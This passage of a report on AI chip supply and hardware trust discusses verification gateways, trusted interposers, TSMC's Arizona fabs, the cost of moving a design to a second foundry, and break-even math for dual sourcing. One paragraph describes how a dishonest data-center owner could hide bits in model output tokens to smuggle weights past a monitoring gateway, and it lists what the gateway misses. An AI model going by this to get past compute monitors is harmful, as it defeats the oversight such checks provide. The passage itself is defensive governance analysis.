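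Some of the gateway's processors would belong to the owner and others to the auditor. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, would give each side a copy of what the other's processors sent. Each side could use these copies to check the other's chips, whichever foundry made them. The two sides would jointly generate any random numbers the gateway needed, using commitments like those in Myst.

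A software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second of a typical data-center link. Similar devices already run at the higher speed, but the researchers say the complete setup still needs testing.

The biggest remaining leak is in the AI's own answers. If the replay has to tolerate small differences, a dishonest owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). With 200,000 GPUs at full speed, that adds up to about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact replay on identical hardware could close most of this leak, which is a strong reason to check results on the same chip design. The gateway would also not detect secret computing whose results never left the building, or signals sent by radio or along power lines.

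### A trusted interposer under untrusted chiplets

A buyer could also place controls inside the chip package, using the trusted interposer that *2.5D Root of Trust* describes. Each chiplet's identity is part of the interposer's wiring, so one chiplet can't pose as another. Monitoring circuits check each request for shared memory against a list of permissions and block any that aren't permitted. In simulations, these circuits stopped one processor core from overwriting another's results and from copying a secret key into shared memory.

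In the 64-core test design, these controls increased power use by 13 percent and the longest signal delay by 1.1 percent. Doubling the number of permissions roughly doubled most of the overheads. The researchers completed the layout but tested the design only in simulation.

An AI accelerator would move far more data than the test design, which used very small cores meant for microcontrollers. At the design's reported signal delay, a 32-bit connection would carry about 0.4 gigabytes per second, while an H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory. An interposer made on an old process would have trouble inspecting that much traffic.

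Even if it could, the controls would not catch wrong arithmetic inside a chiplet. The buyer would need a trusted packaging plant as well as a trusted fab, because whoever assembles the package could bypass the interposer's controls.

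## What a second foundry costs and what it does for supply

A buyer that fears losing its supply of accelerators can ask TSMC to make the same chip in another country, or pay a different company to make it. A second TSMC site can use the same layout but would not help if TSMC itself failed. A different foundry would help in that case, but the designer has to redo much of the design work and may get a worse chip.

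### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC planned its Phoenix site in 2020 as a $12 billion project and has since raised the total to $265 billion, most recently by adding $100 billion in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes that increase to a trade deal with Taiwan and puts the total number of fabs and packaging plants at 12. In December, President Trump said the total was $365 billion, but TSMC confirmed that it was still $265 billion, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026).

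Much of this is still a plan. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said he had no firm schedule for the new money because it would depend on the market and customer demand.

Only the first fab, which uses a 4 nm process, is making chips. Wei says its yield nearly matches that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. TSMC is installing machines in the second fab, which should start making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan, according to 张. TSMC began building the third fab in 2025 and the fourth in 2026, and broke ground on the fifth on December 4, 2026. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports that the processes planned for the campus range from 4 nm to A14, a future 1.4 nm process.

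Packaging is further behind. TSMC started work on its first Arizona packaging plant in April 2026 and hopes to offer advanced packaging there before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Until then, a blockade of Taiwan would also delay accelerators made from Phoenix wafers.

Even the finished campus would replace only part of Taiwan's output. TSMC repeated in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it expects Arizona to eventually have about 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2 nm and below. That forecast came before the extra $100 billion, which could raise Arizona's share, but TSMC is also expanding quickly in Taiwan. TSMC's second fab in Japan, due to make 3 nm chips in 2028, will help a little by adding a third country.

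Taiwan's government also limits what TSMC can make abroad. In 2025 it was preparing tighter controls on exports of advanced processes and on chip companies' foreign investments, according to Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). Taiwanese officials later described a rule that would keep overseas fabs two generations behind the newest process at home. If Taiwan enforces this strictly, Arizona could not make A14 chips until TSMC was two generations beyond A14 in Taiwan. The rule matters less for accelerators than for phone chips, because Nvidia has mostly used processes a node or two behind the newest.

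### What the second site costs

At WaferTech, TSMC's earlier fab in the United States, operations took four years to settle down, and profit margins stayed 20 to 25 percent below those on identical products made in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis. TSMC's first Phoenix fab took more than four years to go from the choice of site to volume production, while TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* gives about two years as typical for building a fab in Taiwan.

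TSMC doesn't publish the cost of a wafer at each site, but it reports how much its overseas fabs reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. In October 2026 it expected a reduction of nearly 2 percentage points for the year, growing to 3 to 4 points over the next several years. TSMC's revenue for 2026 should be about $176 billion, so 2 points is roughly $3.5 billion. At the same revenue, 3 to 4 points would be $5.3 billion to $7 billion a year. These figures cover the fabs in Japan and Germany as well.

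Customers pay some of the difference. Wei told investors that wafer prices depend partly on where TSMC makes them, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost her company between 5 and 20 percent more. American taxpayers also pay some, through grants of up to $6.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026).

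A second site run by the same company is still exposed to company-wide problems. In August 2018 a computer virus entered TSMC's network while staff were installing a new machine. It spread to fabs in several Taiwanese cities and disrupted production for about three days. A TSMC fab in Arizona would be safe from such a virus only if the company kept that fab's network separate from those in Taiwan.

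### Moving a design to another foundry

To have Samsung make a GPU designed for TSMC, Nvidia could keep the RTL, the code that describes what the chip does, but would have to redo most of the later steps.

Nvidia's software would first translate the chip's design code into Samsung's standard cells. These differ from TSMC's in size and speed, so engineers would have to rearrange the layout until every signal arrived on time. They might also have to redesign the power wiring. Intel's 18A process, for example, delivers power through wires on the back of the chip, while TSMC's first 2 nm process puts power and signal wires on the same side. Wires on the back also obstruct infrared inspection of the transistors, which is done from that side.

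Nvidia would also have to redesign the memory blocks, clock generators and links to HBM and other GPUs that it designed itself, and license new versions of any that came from suppliers. If a supplier had no version for Samsung's process, Nvidia would have to wait for one or design its own.

Samsung would then make a new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars for a leading-edge chip. The die would probably differ in size and connection points, so it would need a new interposer too. Engineers would write new test programs and run sample chips hot for about 1,000 hours to find parts that wear out early. Server makers would have to approve the finished product. If the first chips had a serious fault, Nvidia would have to correct the masks and wait months for another batch.

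The consulting firm International Business Strategies has estimated that a new 5 nm chip costs about $540 million to design. Moving an existing chip to a second foundry should cost less, because the company can reuse the architecture and most of the software. A few hundred million dollars is a reasonable guess for a large accelerator, but designers rarely publish such figures.

The delay may matter more than the money. In January 2026 Wei said that a customer needs two to three years to make full use of a new process, and another one to two years to reach high volume. In July he put the total at about five years. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, and his figures are for a new product on a new process. A company that moved an existing design to a process already in production could be faster. But Kundojjala and colleagues also thought that leaving TSMC would have meant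 two to three years of inferior products for Apple.

Staying with TSMC is much easier than moving to another foundry. Its A13 process will shrink A14 designs slightly and keep compatible design rules, so customers can reuse their circuit blocks. Each generation a chip designer spends at TSMC adds to the work it would have to redo at another foundry.

### Who has used two foundries

Apple used two foundries in 2015 for the A9, the processor in the iPhone 6s. Samsung made one version on its 14 nm process, and TSMC made another on its 16 nm process. The research firm Chipworks measured the Samsung die at 96 mm² and the TSMC die at 104.5 mm². Some early tests suggested that phones with the TSMC chip had longer battery life, but Apple said the difference in ordinary use was only 2 to 3 percent. Apple showed that a company could sell two versions of a chip as the same product, but it had TSMC make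 all of the next generation.

Tesla is trying something similar with AI5, a chip for its cars, robots and data centers. Elon Musk said in October 2025 that both Samsung and TSMC would make it, and that he wanted to have more chips than the cars needed and use the surplus in data centers. He later said that the two versions would differ slightly because each foundry turns the design into a physical chip in its own way, but that Tesla's software should work identically on both. Tesla has also given Samsung a $16.5 billion contract that covers AI5's successor, AI6.

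Musk says TSMC will make Tesla's AI5 chip in Arizona and Samsung will make it in Texas, so Tesla would have two foundries making the chip, both in the United States.

Some companies use two foundries but have only one source for each chip. In 2020 TSMC made Nvidia's main data-center GPU, the A100, and Samsung made most of Nvidia's gaming GPUs of the same generation. Neither foundry could have taken over the other's chips without a new layout.

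Intel has attracted several foundry customers but is not yet a proven second source for a leading AI accelerator. In 2024 Microsoft chose Intel's 18A process for a chip, and Amazon's cloud division ordered a chip that connects AI processors. On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, an analyst noted that President Trump had linked Apple and Nvidia to Intel's foundry. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called Intel a formidable competitor but said he was not afraid of it.

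Intel may become useful sooner as a packager than as a chipmaker. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed EMIB-T, an Intel method that joins dies with small silicon bridges. Intel's packaging could give buyers more accelerators during the shortage. But an accelerator with a TSMC die and Intel packaging would depend on both companies, so supply would be safer only if TSMC could also package the same chip.

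Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government support, is a more distant alternative. It began making test wafers on a 2 nm process in 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. The chip designers Preferred Networks and Tenstorrent have announced plans to work with it. Rapidus has never run a fab at high volume, so a buyer who needs 100,000 large accelerators could not rely on it yet.

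Musk also plans his own fab, called Terafab. TSMC confirmed in October 2026 that it was discussing use of the fab's capacity, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab it shared with Musk, which would make Terafab another TSMC site rather than a second foundry.

### When a second source pays for itself

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on accelerators and would have to pay 5 percent more to use a second foundry. The extra cost is $500 million a year. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that its main foundry stops production, the second source breaks even when the loss it prevents is

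$$\frac{\$500\text{ million}}{0.02} = \$25\text{ billion}.$$

If the chance of a stoppage is 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18 percent. Nobody knows the true yearly chance, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Extra cost on $10 billion a year | 0.2% yearly chance of a stoppage | 2% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% ($500 million) | $250 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion |
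| 10% ($1 billion) | $500 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| 20% ($2 billion) | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $40 billion |

The second foundry may prevent only part of the loss, though. If it normally makes 30 percent of the company's chips, it probably could not make many more in a crisis, because every other customer of the stopped foundry would also want the second foundry's capacity. It would then prevent about 30 percent of the loss, so the company would break even only if the total loss without a second foundry were about $83 billion.

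A cloud company would rarely lose that much on purchases of $10 billion a year. Its existing accelerators would keep working, so it would lose growth but not its whole business. Apple is more exposed, because it can't sell a phone without a processor. It spent $24 billion at TSMC in 2025, so a 5 percent premium would cost it $1.2 billion, and it would break even by preventing a loss of $60 billion. Apple's sales that year were about $416 billion, so a long stoppage could easily cost it more than that. Yet Apple has stayed with TSMC, probably because using a second foundry would also make its phones slower or less efficient every year.

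Countries have more reason to pay for a second foundry than single companies do. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that a one-year halt at Taiwan's foundries would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing those foundries permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. Bloomberg Economics (2024) put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Much of that loss would fall on people who aren't customers of the foundries, which is a good argument for subsidies.

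The same calculation gives a rough test of whether TSMC's expansion abroad is worth its cost. At a 2 percent yearly chance of losing Taiwan's output, an extra cost of $3.5 billion a year breaks even if the overseas fabs would prevent $175 billion in losses when that happened. That is about a third of the 2021 estimate for a one-year halt. The overseas fabs probably could not prevent that large a loss today, but they might once Arizona has more capacity and its own packaging.

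If TSMC's Arizona plants succeed, they also weaken the case for a second foundry. If output from Phoenix cut the chance of a complete stoppage from 2 to 0.2 percent, the second foundry would have to prevent a loss of $250 billion to justify the same $500 million. A second foundry is worth most to a buyer before TSMC's sites can work independently, or to a buyer who fears that TSMC itself could fail.

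### Benefits without a disaster

A second foundry can also earn back its cost in an ordinary year. Wei expects strong demand until about 2029 or 2030, and said in July that the gap between demand and supply was very large. A company that can't get enough accelerators from TSMC gains from any extra it can buy elsewhere. If it earned 50 cents of profit on each dollar it spent on them, $1 billion of extra chips would cover the $500 million premium.

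Competition might also lower prices. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites people in the supply chain who think the company is asserting its bargaining power more openly. A buyer with a working design at Samsung or Intel could threaten to move some orders there. A 5 percent discount from TSMC would roughly pay for the second source, even if the buyer never used it in an emergency. For the threat to be credible, the buyer would have to finish the second layout and keep it up to date.

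Tesla probably made its choice more for these gains than out of fear of war, which fits Thompson's view that companies rarely pay to insure themselves against war.

### Spending on supply and spending on trust

The company in the example could spend the same $500 million on a second security chip for each accelerator, since Aarne and Petrie roughly estimate that this would raise security costs from 5 to 10 percent of the accelerator's cost. An attacker would then have to compromise both security chips to send a false report, but the company would get no extra accelerators if TSMC stopped production.

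Duplicating the security chip alone might cost less. International Business Strategies put the cost of designing a 28 nm chip at about $50 million, roughly a tenth of its figure for 5 nm. Spread over $10 billion worth of accelerators, or 250,000 at $40,000 each, a second $50 million design would add $200 to the cost of each one, or 0.5 percent. Manufacture, testing and the tamper-resistant enclosure would cost extra.

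| What the company pays for | Extra cost on $10 billion of accelerators | Effect on supply | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators from a second TSMC site | $500 million to $2 billion, at AMD's range | Protects against a local disaster, once packaging is local too | Little, because TSMC still controls both sites |
| Accelerators from a second foundry, used separately | $500 million, as assumed above | Keeps part of the supply if TSMC fails | Limits how many chips one foundry can alter, but catches no errors |
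| The same, with 1% of the work repeated on the other foundry's chips | About $600 million | Much the same | Can catch frequent errors |
| Two security chips that must agree | About $500 million | Makes each device depend on two suppliers | Protects reports unless both chips are compromised |

The spending on supply in the third row also provides the cheapest way to gain trust in the chips. Once the company has bought accelerators from two foundries, it needs only about $100 million of additional hardware to repeat 1 percent of its work as a check, though this would still miss a backdoor from a shared designer.

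Even without any checks, a credible second foundry gives TSMC more reason to fear losing customers if it tampers with their chips. This helps every customer, including those who never pay for a second layout.

Requiring two security chips to agree makes supply less secure, but stockpiling can solve much of that problem. Security chips are small and can be made on older processes, so a company could store several years' supply. It could not do the same with accelerators, because they are expensive and soon fall behind newer models. The stored security chips should create their keys only when the company puts them into use, so that a warehouse thief would find no keys to copy.
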